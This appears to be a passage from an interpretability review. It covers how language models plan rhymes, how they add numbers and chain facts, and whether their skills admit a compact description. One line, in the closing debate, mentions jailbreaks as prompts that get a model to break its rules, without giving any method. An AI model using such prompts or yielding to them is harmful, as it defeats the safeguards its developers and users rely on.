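Only Gemma 3 27B makes much use of the information at the line break. In the largest Qwen and Llama models, a probe can detect the coming rhyme there, but replacing everything at that position hardly affects the rhyme. Attention may have copied the sound of the line's last word to the line break without any later step using it. Someone relying on probes alone would have concluded that all three models plan the rhyme at the line break.

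Ma and Rui traced how information about the rhyme moves from the last word to the line break in Gemma 3 27B. Swapping the activation at the last word changed the rhyme in the early layers but stopped working around layer 30 of 62, just as swapping the activation at the line break started to work. In the single best layer, swapping the line break's activation switched the rhyme 63 per cent of the time. Changing only what five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 carried from the last word to the line break switched it 57 per cent of the time. Replacing feed-forward blocks at the line break had no effect. So for this one step, they can say which parts of the network move the information and where. However, the rate in the best layer ranged from 40 to 90 per cent across only five pairs.

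This experiment doesn't settle whether any of these models plans. A model that improvises also has to get the sound from the first line when it reaches the rhyme, so a swap at the last word would change its rhyme too. The prompts also supplied the first few words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", and the researchers counted only whether the ending changed. To distinguish planning from improvisation, we need to know whether the coming rhyme affects the words before it.

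### Do the earlier words lead up to the rhyme?

Maar and colleagues tested this by taking the second line out of its poem. In one couplet by Gemma 2 9B, the first line describes a house built of brick and the second is "And stood for years, enduring every trick". The researchers deleted the first line and the word "trick", then had the model complete what remained. With "brick" gone, there was nothing left to rhyme with, so if the model still tended to choose a word with that sound, the earlier words in the second line must have made it more likely.

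In all 23 models, this happened more often than chance, which the researchers estimated from how often the other rhyme families turned up. Lines that a model wrote while steered towards a new rhyme led to that rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to the original one. The steering had therefore changed the middle of the line as well as its end. In the brick couplet, for example, steering towards "-ain" replaced "every trick" with "sun and rain". The researchers conclude that planning is universal, at least in models with 1 billion weights or more.

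That conclusion may be too strong, because a poem's subject could produce some of the same effect. First lines that end in "night" or "light" are often about darkness, and a second line about darkness may well suggest "light" even to someone who has never seen the first. The steering vector could encode this subject as well as the sound, since it comes from averages of such lines. Maar and colleagues balanced the ending words in some of their training data, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

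Hanna and Ameisen ran a different test and found little backward planning. They studied five Qwen-3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion weights, using a transcoder for each layer. A larger Qwen model wrote 985 first lines on 43 topics, and the five models completed them. The 14-billion-weight model found an exact rhyme about 60 per cent of the time, or about 80 per cent counting pairs such as "craze" and "page", which share only a vowel sound.

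In the larger models, researchers could describe a circuit for planning a rhyme. One couplet a model wrote is "Fury burns where calm once stayed, / Hope flickers where the shadows laid". The model shows little sign of a plan when it begins the second line. Partway through, features for "near the end of a line of poetry" become active and make it attend to the end of the first line. It brings over the features for the sound "-ayed", which stay active until it writes "laid". Other features then make it end the line.

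The researchers next tried to change the rhyme. At the end of the first line, they multiplied the features for the original sound by −3, which reverses their effect, and added the features for another sound at seven times their usual strength. The 14-billion-weight model then produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. The words in the middle of the line also changed, which raised the question of whether they suited the new rhyme better.

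Researchers tested whether the changes that steering made to the middle of a line prepared for the new rhyme. They removed the last word from the original line and from the steered line, then had the model finish both while still steering it towards the new rhyme. If the changes had been preparation, the model should have produced the new rhyme more often after the steered line. It produced the rhyme about as often after the original line, so the changes were mostly not preparation.

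This is a stricter comparison than the one by Maar and colleagues, because it judges two lines by how well they lead to the same rhyme. But it also depends on finding the right features, and Hanna and Ameisen's rule for identifying rhyme features missed a fair number of them. If some features for the old sound remained active, the steered line may have been leading toward two rhymes at once.

Both groups may be right if models prepare for a rhyme only in the last few words. Hanna and Ameisen found hints of this. In some couplets by the 14-billion-weight model, a feature for "night" became active a few words early, in time for the model to write "in the night". Such features appeared in only a small minority of couplets. When they added such features while models were continuing children's stories, the models sometimes wrote a whole phrase that suited the feature's word, and larger models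 did so more often.

Maar and colleagues saw something similar in Gemma 2 9B. They steered it at the line break and looked at places in the second line where steering changed what it was about to write. Two attention heads, in layers 30 and 31, read the end of the first line throughout the second, but they mattered mainly near the end. The researchers then removed the steering and gave only these two heads the outputs they had had under it. In the brick couplet, the score for the first token of "sun and rain", minus the score for the first token of "every trick", was:

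| Run | Difference in scores |
|---|---|
| No steering | −2.60 |
| Two heads changed | 4.61 |
| Full steering | 5.48 |

Steering raised the difference by 8.08, and the two heads alone raised it by 7.21, or 89 per cent as much. Across the four couplets, that share ranged from 59 to 93 per cent. So the choice between "every" and "sun", a few words before the end, depends heavily on information that the two heads carry over from the first line, which is backward planning over a short distance. Steering also had some effect further back. When the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B from "-ee" to "-ight", its most likely next word after the opening "Now" changed from "it" to "all", but its probabilities there were otherwise similar.

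### Small models and a corrected replication

Two papers by Jacopin look for Anthropic's effect in some of the smallest models that can rhyme. The first, *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026), used cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. "Prolepsis" is his name for a pattern in which a model commits to an answer early, certain attention heads maintain that commitment, and no later layer corrects it.

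Gemma 2 2B never rhymed when given only one line, so the researcher put a finished couplet before it. One prompt then continues "She wandered in the dark about, / And found a hidden passage", and the model has to supply a last word that rhymes with "about". The researcher suppressed the features for "-out" and injected one for "around", one token at a time. The probability of "around" as the last word stayed near 0.00000005 when he intervened at any token except the last, where it rose to 0.46.

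The first version of the paper, from April 2026, called this a replication of Anthropic's result, but a July correction withdrew part of that claim. Anthropic found the effect at the line break, a line before the rhyme. Jacopin found it at the end of the prompt, where the model was about to write the rhyming word, and the same intervention had no effect at the line break.

His second paper, *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026), published in September, examines this difference. It tests seven combinations of model and transcoder, using four models of 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights. In each combination, the intervention worked at only one position, which was the last token of the prompt in six cases and the token before it in the seventh. In two combinations, the injected word's probability rose to 0.48 and 0.85, enough to change what the model would write. In the other five, it reached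 at most 0.009.

The position of the effect suggests only weakly that these models choose the rhyme as they write it. A feature that pushes the model to write "around" will naturally work best just before the next word. Jacopin checked this by injecting randomly chosen features in three of the combinations. In 25 of 30 trials, the random feature also raised the probability of its own word most at the last position, although far less than the real one did. The test therefore shows where injecting a feature most easily changes the model's word, which may not be where the model chooses it.

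He then had the models write a whole line, as Anthropic had done, and intervened at the line break before it. In one setting, the injected "around" became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 cases, but the line often still ended in the original rhyme, as in "Around the beach he soon found out." With the intervention, 38 of the 720 lines ended in the new rhyme, compared with 21 without it, but some of these lines merely repeated "around". When he excluded lines in which the word had already appeared before the end, 4 remained with the intervention and 20 without it. Across 8,640 lines from four combinations, he found no sign that steering at the line break redirected the rhyme.

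The last experiment used pairs of prompts that differed only in the final word of the third line. Without using a transcoder, it replaced the whole activation at the line break, in every layer, with the one from the other prompt. Gemma 2 2B then used the other prompt's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the swap, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The activations at the line break did differ between the two prompts, so they contained some trace of the last word, but it didn't affect the rhyme.

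Jacopin earlier concluded that such models improvise, but he now says only that his tests did not recover a plan at the line break. This more cautious wording is right. Ma and Rui found that in every Gemma 3 model smaller than 27 billion weights, the rhyme came from the last word of the line, and a swap at the line break had no effect. Gemma 2 2B could work the same way, in which case a swap at the line break would fail whether or not the model plans.

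### Why the studies disagree

Model size explains some of the pattern. Hanna and Ameisen found that both kinds of planning improve with size, and that forward planning improves first. Jacopin estimates that Claude 3.5 Haiku is a hundred to a thousand times the size of the models he tested. But size can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma 2 9B responds strongly to steering at the line break and Llama 3 70B does not. Jacopin also got stronger effects in a 0.6-billion-weight Qwen model than in the 1.7-billion-weight version, though both effects were tiny.

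He suggested in the first paper that depth might matter. In Gemma 2 2B, with 26 layers, candidate rhymes appear in the middle layers and last until the output. In Llama 3.2 1B, with 16, they appear and then fade. The comparison involves only two models, which differ in much more than depth, and he now calls the idea a hypothesis. In Ma and Rui's tests, the 1-billion-weight Llama switched its rhyme 59 per cent of the time after a swap at the last word, so a shallow network can carry a rhyme through to the end of a line.

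Training may matter as well as size. Maar and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions scored higher on their planning measures than versions without that training. Hanna and Ameisen suggest a possible reason. A model learning to predict existing text is always given the correct earlier words, so a poor word choice in the middle of a line never affects how the line ends. A model trained by reinforcement learning on text it has generated must continue from its own earlier words, even when they make the line harder to finish. Claude 3.5 Haiku is a finished commercial model, whereas Jacopin's small models had only the basic training.

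The quality of the transcoder affects how strong an intervention looks. In Jacopin's experiments, the best effect varied by more than six orders of magnitude and depended more on the transcoder than on the model. Replacing one injected feature with another in the same transcoder changed the effect from 3.5 times the baseline to 33,860 times. His features also differed in kind from Anthropic's. Lindsey and colleagues traced backwards from "rabbit" to find features that contributed to the choice of that word. Jacopin had no tool for that, so he searched for features that directly promote a rhyming word. Such features mean something like "say 'around' now", which fits what happened when he injected one at the line break.

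Poor transcoders can't explain all the negative results, though, because Jacopin's swap and Ma and Rui's both replaced the whole activation at the line break without using a transcoder. The Qwen-3 transcoders can also detect a plan, at least when it is one word ahead and concerns a specific word. Hanna and Ameisen used them to study sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". To write "an" instead of "a", a model has to have the noun ready one word early. The 14-billion-weight model got more than 80 per cent of the "an" cases right, while the two smallest always wrote "a". In the larger models, a feature for "accountant" was active before the article. Removing such features made "an" less likely, and strengthening them often corrected models that had chosen the wrong article.

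**Plans that the tools miss** are harder to rule out. Swapping the whole activation at one position covers everything stored there, but a plan could be stored elsewhere or in several places at once. Gemma 3 27B can rhyme using information from either the last word of the first line or the line break, so testing only one of them may underestimate how much rhyme information the model stores. According to Maar and colleagues, Lindsey and colleagues did not examine the last word of the first line, so we don't know whether Claude also stores a copy of the plan there.

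One method's failure is also weak evidence. In Jacopin's first paper, six methods that don't use a transcoder, including steering with average differences, all failed to redirect Gemma 2 2B's rhyme. Maar and colleagues succeeded in 23 models with the same general approach to steering. The two studies used different prompts and settings, and Jacopin has since limited his claim to the methods he tried.

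Much of the disagreement shrinks when the rhyme sound is considered separately from the specific rhyme word. The steering and swap experiments on open models show that the sound at the end of the first line affects the rhyme. In the couplets from Qwen-3 and Gemma 2 9B, that sound affects the second line's wording mostly near the end. Only the experiments on Claude show that the model has a specific last word in place before it begins the line, and that this word affects the wording well before the end. Large open models may still do the same in some poems, since Hanna and Ameisen tested models only up to 14 billion weights, and Ma and Rui did not test whether the model had chosen a particular word.

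### The procedure so far

The pseudocode below combines the steps that these experiments support. SHOWN means interventions support the step in at least one model and no result contradicts it for that model. DISPUTED means models differ or researchers disagree. UNKNOWN means none of these studies gives a rule for the step.

```
sound = ending_sound(line_1)                  # SHOWN
keep sound at the last word of line_1         # SHOWN
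copy sound to the line break                  # DISPUTED
target = choose(words_with(sound))            # DISPUTED

until line_2 is finished:
    if near_end(line_2):                      # SHOWN
        fetch sound from the end of line_1    # SHOWN
        if there is no target:
            target = choose(words_with(sound))  # DISPUTED
    write next_word(text_so_far, target)      # DISPUTED

ending_sound: how spelling becomes sound      # UNKNOWN
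choose: how one rhyme beats another           # UNKNOWN
near_end: how the model judges the length     # UNKNOWN
next_word: how the target shapes a sentence   # UNKNOWN
```

The program covers two types of model. In Claude's rabbit couplet, the program's fourth line sets a target before the second line of verse begins, and the target affects every call to `next_word` where it can help. In most of the Qwen-3 couplets, the model seems to skip that step and choose a target only near the end. Ma and Rui have shown the copy to the line break in Gemma 3 27B but found no use of it in the other models they tested.

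Nobody could run this program without the original network, because the four functions at the bottom contain most of the skill. A programmer could fill in `words_with` from a pronouncing dictionary, but the result would rhyme more correctly than the model does. Qwen-3's tendency to pair "craze" with "page" is part of its procedure, so a faithful program would have to reproduce it. Hanna and Ameisen found that the model represents a sound such as "-ayed" with separate features for the vowel and the final consonant, so it might produce these imperfect rhymes by matching the vowel and missing the consonant.

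The function `choose` is the biggest gap. Anthropic's graph shows that "rabbit" and "habit" were both candidates and that the model chose "rabbit". The carrot in the first line is an obvious reason, but the graph doesn't give a rule for predicting the choice in another poem. In the couplet about primes, "passed", "vast" and "cast" all fit the rhyme, but only some of them can complete a true statement about the number Euclid constructs. None of these experiments used a line whose last word had to make an argument correct, so they don't show how a model would weigh the rhyme against the mathematics, or whether it would choose the word before working out the proof.

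## How language models handle the mathematics

The couplet's last word has to complete a true statement as well as a rhyme, so an account of the skill must also cover the mathematics. Most of what researchers know about mathematics inside language models concerns addition. Euclid's argument doesn't require working out a sum, since the couplet never calculates "their product, plus one". Addition is still a good test of whether a model's method can be written down, because it has clear right answers and several groups have studied it in the same models and described the method differently.

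### Adding 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku can add 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. Lindsey and colleagues traced the calculation with an attribution graph and found two parallel paths. On the first, features for "a number near 36" and "a number near 60" lead to a feature for "the sum is near 92". The second path uses what is in effect a memorised addition table for single digits. On it, a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 leads to a feature for "the sum ends in 5".

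The two results together determine the answer. Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, and 92 is 3 away from 95 but 7 away from 85. So the rough estimate can be off by up to 4 and still lead to 95, but an estimate of 89 would lead to 85. This method has no separate step for carrying a one from the units to the tens, because the rough sum already includes it. If Llama adds in a similar way, that might be why the 2026 search for a carry variable in it found nothing the model relied on.

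The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 also works outside sums. In one academic citation, Claude had to supply the year in which volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared. The journal began in 1960, so the answer is 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the feature was active just before Claude wrote it. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for numbers that both end in 9, Claude wrote 1998 instead. Several tasks can therefore use the same piece of arithmetic, much as programs share a subroutine. How Claude recognises that a citation requires addition remains unexplained.

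Features like these also appear outside Claude and can be found without Anthropic's transcoder. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) identifies single neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that track the last digit of a sum, its tens digit, and whether it is odd or even.

### Numbers on circles

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) gave three open models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, every addition problem with two numbers below 100. All three models represent a number by its position on several circles and its distance along a line, a shape the researchers call a generalised helix. The circles have periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, so a number's position on each circle repeats after that many steps. To add two numbers, the models combine the numbers' rotations, as in the Clock method that small networks learn for modular addition.

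For 36 + 59, the rotations work out as follows, in fractions of a turn:

| Period | 36 | 59 | Total | What the position shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | The sum is odd |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.95 | Its last two digits are 95 |

The circle with period 100 gives every number from 0 to 99 its own position, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a slight error could turn 95 into 94 or 96. On the circle with period 10 they are 36 degrees apart, so the same error is less likely to change the last digit. The line separates 95 from 195, which share the same point on both circles. Using the large circle and the line for the rough size and the smaller circles for the last digit looks a lot like what Claude does.

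The researchers tested this by giving GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number, then replacing the activation at that number with the helix for the right one. At the best layer, this raised the right answer's score 86 per cent as much as pasting in the model's full activation for the right number. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two numbers to the end of the sum. Feed-forward blocks in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the total, and later blocks turn that into an answer.

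Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that those middle blocks turn two helices into one by using the trigonometric identities for adding angles, but they couldn't isolate the calculation. They say it could be one of several methods the models use at once.

### A bag of heuristics

An earlier study of some of the same models reached what sounds like the opposite conclusion. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argued that the models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules that each cover some cases, rather than with a proper algorithm or memorised answers, the two explanations usually considered at the time.

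When Llama3-8B calculates 226 − 68, one neuron is active because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and this neuron raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to different patterns, such as an even first number. The answer, 158, gets the highest total because enough neurons raise its score, although no single rule identifies it.

The model needed only about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers to do one type of arithmetic. The researchers' software matched 91 per cent of these neurons to a rule that people can state. When the researchers switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems that rule covers fell from about 95 per cent by an average of 29 points, a larger drop than on other problems. Other rules evidently made up for part of the loss.

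The problems the model got wrong had more applicable rules on average than the ones it got right, but those rules gave the correct answer slightly less total support.

The researchers chose the types of rule themselves, and they warn that people tend to impose their own categories on a model. A neuron that is active whenever a sum ends in 5 fits their description of a heuristic, but it would also fit a description in terms of circles.

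### How the accounts fit together

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that fit both descriptions. Most of layer 18's contribution to addition comes from 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of those in the layer. Removing them cut the model's accuracy on sums from 95 to 24 per cent, while removing all the other neurons in the layer cut it only to 86 per cent.

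Individually, these neurons resemble heuristics. One, for example, handles an even number plus an odd one. But the neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and the outputs of each group add up to an arrow that points to the sum's position on the circle with that period. When the researchers removed only the two neurons for odd and even, the model's probabilities shifted towards the numbers on either side of the right answer, as expected after losing the circle with period 2.

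Llama's neurons may also perform the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate. Each neuron computes two values from its input and multiplies them, and the trigonometric identities require such products. In questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons computed one value from the starting point and the other from the amount to add. In plain sums, however, both values depended on both numbers, so the evidence that Llama uses the identities is incomplete.

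Llama answers "what month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. Guessing from small networks could mislead a reader here too, because Llama arranges the months in a circle and one would expect it to move six places around that circle of twelve. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of the model's state from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February", and copying from the August question into a plain sum tended to produce 14. They have not worked out how the model converts 14 into a month.

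Longer sums raise a different problem, because a model writes the leftmost digit before the digits that determine its carry. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Qwen3-4B, using sums of three ten-digit numbers. In a smaller sum, 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11. Together they add 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 to the hundreds column, and the carry is the whole-number part, 1. The model's activations vary smoothly with this total instead of jumping from one carry to the next. Wen and colleagues attribute the model's errors to noise when the total is close to a whole number, where the carry changes. If the true total is 0.98 and the model's estimate is 1.02, the digit comes out one too high. Much of the evidence comes from probes, which can detect information that a model doesn't use, as the rhyme experiments showed.

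These results may not hold for other models. According to *Convergent Evolution* (2026), models trained from scratch on addition develop circles if they have to write the answer in several tokens. If the answer is a single token, the representation depends on the optimiser, the rule for updating the weights during training.

### Can overlapping rules be an algorithm?

A bag of heuristics is still a procedure someone could write down as a program. For each possible answer, the program adds up the votes of all the rules that apply, and it returns the answer with the highest total. Most of the program's content is in the list of rules and the strength of each vote. In this debate, "no algorithm" means that the model has no short sequence of steps that works for every pair of numbers.

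GPT-J gets only 80.5 per cent of two-number sums below 100 right. A program that only adds rotations gets every sum right. It can therefore describe GPT-J's general method, but it can't predict which sums GPT-J will get wrong. To reproduce those errors, the program must also include the uneven strengths of individual rules. How much of that detail to include depends on whether the reader wants to understand how GPT-J adds or to predict its answers.

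Overlap between the rules also makes them harder to test. If a researcher removes one rule and the others still produce the right answer, the removed rule can look unimportant even though the model normally uses it. A program with half the rules missing may do well on most sums, so a high score doesn't show that the list of rules is complete.

### From Dallas to Austin

A proof also depends on recalling facts and using one step to reach the next. The best-studied example of this in a language model is the question about Dallas, where replacing Texas with California changed Claude's answer from Austin to Sacramento.

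Lindsey and colleagues also weakened groups of features one at a time. When they weakened the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features became less active and Claude named other state capitals. When they weakened the "say a capital" features, Claude gave completions that weren't capitals. Weakening the features for the word "capital" left the "Texas" features largely unchanged. Claude therefore represents the place separately from the kind of answer required, and combines the two to reach "Austin".

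The graph also contained a shortcut in which "Dallas" directly promoted "Austin". Claude seems to use both routes at once, so a faithful program for even this question would need both.

Other models often fail at such chains. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews evidence that models can recall each of two facts and still get the combined question wrong, often because later layers don't use an intermediate fact that the model has retrieved. Llama's mistakes about months fit this pattern. Feucht and colleagues took month questions that Llama had answered wrongly, such as which month is twenty months after October, and copied its internal state into a plain sum. In 63 per cent of cases Llama then gave the correct total (30 in this example), so it had done the addition but failed to turn the result into a month.

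Researchers don't agree on how general the step-by-step method is. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) found that models trained on chains of facts look up the intermediate facts layer by layer, and proved that this method needs more layers as the chain gets longer. A network with a fixed number of layers could therefore follow only a limited number of steps without writing out intermediate results. But *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) argues that layer-by-layer recall can't be the whole explanation, because the surrounding text can also bring up facts from later in the chain. In an artificial setting, *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) describes a one-layer network that answers two-step questions with a shortcut that only imitates two-step reasoning.

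### Euclid's argument

No published study seems to explain how a language model produces Euclid's argument, or any other particular proof. The closest work is on steering. *Steering LLMs for Formal Theorem Proving* (2025) identifies directions in the activations that are associated with reasoning in ordinary language, and reports that adding them helps models prove theorems in a formal language that a computer can check. It doesn't explain where a step such as "multiply them and add one" comes from.

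A model could write the same couplet by recalling Euclid's proof as familiar text or by working out why adding one is useful. One way to tell which it did would be to ask for a related proof in which the familiar step fails. For instance, there are infinitely many primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, but multiplying a list of them and adding one does not prove it. With 3, 7 and 11, the result is 232, or 8 × 29, and neither 2 nor 29 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4.

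Multiplying the product by 4 and subtracting one does work. This gives 923, or 13 × 71, and 71 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. The result always leaves that remainder, so at least one of its prime factors must too, and no prime on the list divides the result. A model that has only memorised Euclid's words would tend to write "plus one" instead.

Even a correct answer wouldn't be conclusive, because this proof is also in textbooks and the model could have memorized it. A researcher would have to look for an internal variable that represents the property the new number must have, then change that variable and see whether the construction changes to match. The Dallas experiment did something similar for a single fact. A proof has more steps, and some of them, such as the fact that every whole number above one has a prime factor, may not appear in the couplet.

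### Where the rhyme and the proof meet

In the couplet's first line, "Suppose you list the primes from first to last", the word "last" sets the rhyme and introduces the assumption that the list ends. Without that assumption, the primes on the list could not all be multiplied together.

In the second line, "Their product, plus one, shows a prime you passed", the proof limits the choice of rhyme. "Missed" would fit the proof but doesn't rhyme. "Vast" rhymes, but the proof doesn't show that the missing prime is large. Only "passed" meets both conditions. A model could find it by adding a score for sound to a score for meaning, much as "near 92" and "ends in 5" together give 95.

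The comparison with addition soon breaks down, however. Exactly one number near 92 ends in 5, but a line of verse may have no ending that both rhymes and makes the argument correct. The writer then has to change the earlier words, and with them the way the proof is put. Suppose the first line had a different ending:

> Suppose you list the primes, however long;
> Their product, plus one, proves the listing wrong.

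The mathematics is the same, but the original couplet concludes that a missing prime exists, while this one concludes that the list can't be complete. The new rhyme also made "proves" a better verb than "shows". So the rhyme affects the wording well before the last word, and the proof determines which rewordings are acceptable.

This suggests an experiment that nobody seems to have tried. A researcher could change the planned rhyme sound from "last" to "long" at the end of the first line and let the model finish the couplet. If the model reworded the second line but kept the argument correct, the planned rhyme must have influenced how it expressed the proof. If it wrote "shows a prime that's long", the rhyme would have taken priority over the mathematics.

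### Evidence on combined skills

Behavioural tests suggest that models can combine skills in ways they are unlikely to have seen in training. *Skill-Mix* (2023) introduced a test in which a model must write roughly three sentences on a fairly uncommon topic, such as duelling, using several skills picked at random from a list. With a list of 100 skills, there are about 75 million ways to choose five, even before picking a topic, so the training text is unlikely to contain a passage that fits. Larger models can generally combine more skills at once.

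A rhyming proof is weaker evidence of this ability, because people have written proofs in verse and a model may have read some. Rhyme and proof may also be harder to combine than most pairs of skills. *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024) notes that combining a rhetorical skill with a logical one might be harder than combining two of the same kind, so its tests include mixed sets. But these tests score only the text a model writes, so they don't show how it combines the skills internally.

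The clearest results from experiments that look inside models involve one operation passing its result to another. *Assign and Add* (2026) studied a small model that adds numbers given either directly or as the values of variables. The model appears to use attention to fetch the variables' values, then use the same addition circuit in both cases. In Llama, the addition neurons produce 14 before later layers look up a month. If one operation finishes before the next begins, a researcher can study them separately and join the two accounts where the result is passed on. Rhyme and proof are harder to separate because both constrain the choice of the same words.

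Even in arithmetic, the effect of one part of a model can depend on what the rest is doing. When Claude is given 4 + 5 alone, the features for that sum push it to output 9. Lindsey and colleagues gave it (4 + 5) * 3, and it correctly answered 27. The same features still pushed towards 9, but features that respond to the type of expression led later parts of the model to use 9 as an intermediate result. Someone who had studied only plain sums would have found the right features and still predicted the wrong answer. An account of how a model writes proofs in prose could likewise fail when the proof has to rhyme.

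Superposition is another reason to expect trouble. Verse and number theory seldom occur together, so some of their features could share neurons with little loss of accuracy. Those features would then interfere when both were present, as in the pentagon. The interference would be strongest in a rhyming proof and hard to see in experiments on either skill alone. Nobody has measured whether this happens in Claude or any other large model.

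## Whether the whole skill has a compact description

The couplet about primes is one product of a much wider skill. Someone could ask the same model to prove in verse that the square root of 2 is irrational, or to set Pythagoras's theorem in a fish market. A good fish-market poem might point out that a fishmonger's scales have to balance, just as the two sides of the theorem's equation do. To find that line, a writer has to connect several facts that don't follow from the theorem: fishmongers weigh fish, weighing scales balance, an equation is a kind of balance, and fish have scales of their own.

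Suppose researchers filled in every unknown function in the rhyming program and wrote a similar program for the mathematics. Claim 2 holds if the result is much shorter, or at least much better organised, than the weights. Facts like the ones about fish are the main reason to doubt that it could be short.

### The argument from a complicated world

Much of the debate about this goes back to a 2022 tweet by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent early writer on the dangers of advanced AI. The tweet was about how hard it would be for "mortal humans" to secure an AI made of matrices of billions of inscrutable floating-point numbers. In context, "secure" meant safe from jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its rules.

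Byrnes (2025), in *Inscrutability was always inevitable, right?*, considers the alternative of programmers writing knowledge into an AI's source code. To include the fact that tyres are usually black, they would also have to cover the different types of tyre, the ones that aren't black, and the black ones that look brown because they are muddy. Byrnes argues that code containing such facts would become too long for anyone to understand. His example is Cyc, a project that spent decades entering common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand.

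The alternative is to write a program that learns about tyres for itself. Such a program can be short and clear, but so was the program that trained GPT-3, and Yudkowsky was calling models like GPT-3 inscrutable.

Byrnes also argues that replacing the matrices with a diagram of causes and effects would not make the model easier to understand. The diagram would have 175 billion unlabelled arrows, each described by a statement such as "Node 484280985 connects to Node 687664334 with weight 0.034". Using fewer numbers doesn't look promising either. An average adult knows about 20,000 words, so a model with only 175,000 numbers would have fewer than nine per word, even if it stored no facts about things such as tyres.

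The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn had made a similar argument in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023). 1a3orn thinks that if an entirely different kind of learning system predicted human writing as well as GPT-4 does, it would obviously be no simpler inside, because people write about everything that exists and many things that don't, and the system would have to represent all of it. On this view, the difficulty of understanding a language model comes mostly from the subject matter of human writing rather than from the model's matrices.

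This seems right. Any program that writes good verse on any theorem must contain a vast number of facts or get them from somewhere. But the argument doesn't show that the facts can't be separated from the procedures that use them.

### A large store in a readable format

1a3orn leaves open the possibility that trained networks can be understood. The essay imagines an astronomer in 1600 who looks at Tycho Brahe's tables of observations and calls the movements of the stars inscrutable. Those tables helped Kepler discover his laws, so the astronomer would have mistaken his own confusion for a property of the sky.

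The example only partly supports claim 2, though. Kepler's laws are the same for every planet, but you can't predict where Mars will be tonight from them alone. You also need six numbers that give the size, shape and orientation of Mars's orbit and its position at some moment. The full description is a short procedure and a table with a row for each planet. A language model might have the same kind of description, but with an enormously longer table.

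According to one reply to Byrnes, people might have hoped the learning program would produce concepts in a known format, each doing a known job in a known way. There might be a billion of them, too many for anyone to read, but a reader could look up any one and understand what it did.

However, every language model already consists of a short program, such as Karpathy's file of about 200 lines, and a large table of weights. If that counted as a compact description, claim 2 would be as trivial as claim 1. The split is informative only if each entry in the table has a meaning of its own, so that someone can find the entry for Mars, change it, and predict how the model's answers about Mars will change while its other answers stay the same.

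Some experiments suggest that language models' skills can partly be described compactly. When researchers replaced Texas with California inside Claude, the same procedure found California's capital. 1a3orn mentions that researchers have edited a language model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Claude also uses the same feature to add 6 and 9 in plain sums and when working out the year of a journal volume.

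But Claude also linked "Dallas" directly to "Austin" without going through Texas, and much of Llama's arithmetic depends on overlapping rules. Another commenter on Byrnes's post argues that early AI safety researchers expected a system's decision process to be short and separable from its picture of the world, so that it could be connected to a different picture. The commenter says that training a language model mixes the two in a single network. The experiments fit something between these views, with some shared procedures, some clean entries, and many shortcuts that are neither.

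Another reply is that engineers get secure software by restricting how people write it, and that proving things about an existing program can be very hard, as the Collatz conjecture illustrates. Designing networks for extraction applies a similar idea to readability. This approach might produce a different model with a compact description, but it doesn't provide one for Claude.

### Short programs that grow into long ones

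In *Glass box learners want to be black box*, an essay he calls intuitive speculation, Wyeth (2025) is less hopeful about the contents of the table. He thinks a fairly short algorithm for intelligence probably exists, but that it would learn and modify itself until it looked like noise. He reasons from data compression. A program can shrink a file that contains a regular pattern by storing the pattern once and referring back to it. Once no patterns are left to remove, what remains looks random. If understanding the world means compressing it, a system that understands a great deal will look like noise from outside.

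A ZIP file also looks like noise until someone opens it with the right program. Stored information is readable only to someone who has the decoder, and the decoder can be short even when the file is huge. Finding the coordinates in which modular multiplication turned into addition was a small example of finding such a decoder. Wyeth's argument gives a reason to expect that the decoder will be hard to guess, but no reason to think that it doesn't exist.

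A commenter on Wyeth's essay quotes a stronger objection from a writer called Kaarel. It concerns a system with a fixed structure that people understand, where learning only fills in the content. Kaarel thinks such a system would almost certainly either make no progress toward impressive mathematics without an absurd amount of computing power, or succeed by building new ways of thinking out of its content. In the second case, people who understand the fixed structure would wrongly believe they understood the system. They would be like someone who knows the physical laws of a universe but has never studied the living things in it.

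Kaarel gives a smaller example of the same gap. A cube is easy to describe, and you can rotate it in 24 ways so that it fits back into the same space. These rotations correspond exactly to the 24 ways of rearranging four objects, because each one rearranges the cube's four long diagonals in a different way. Few people can see this from the definition of a cube, although the definition implies it.

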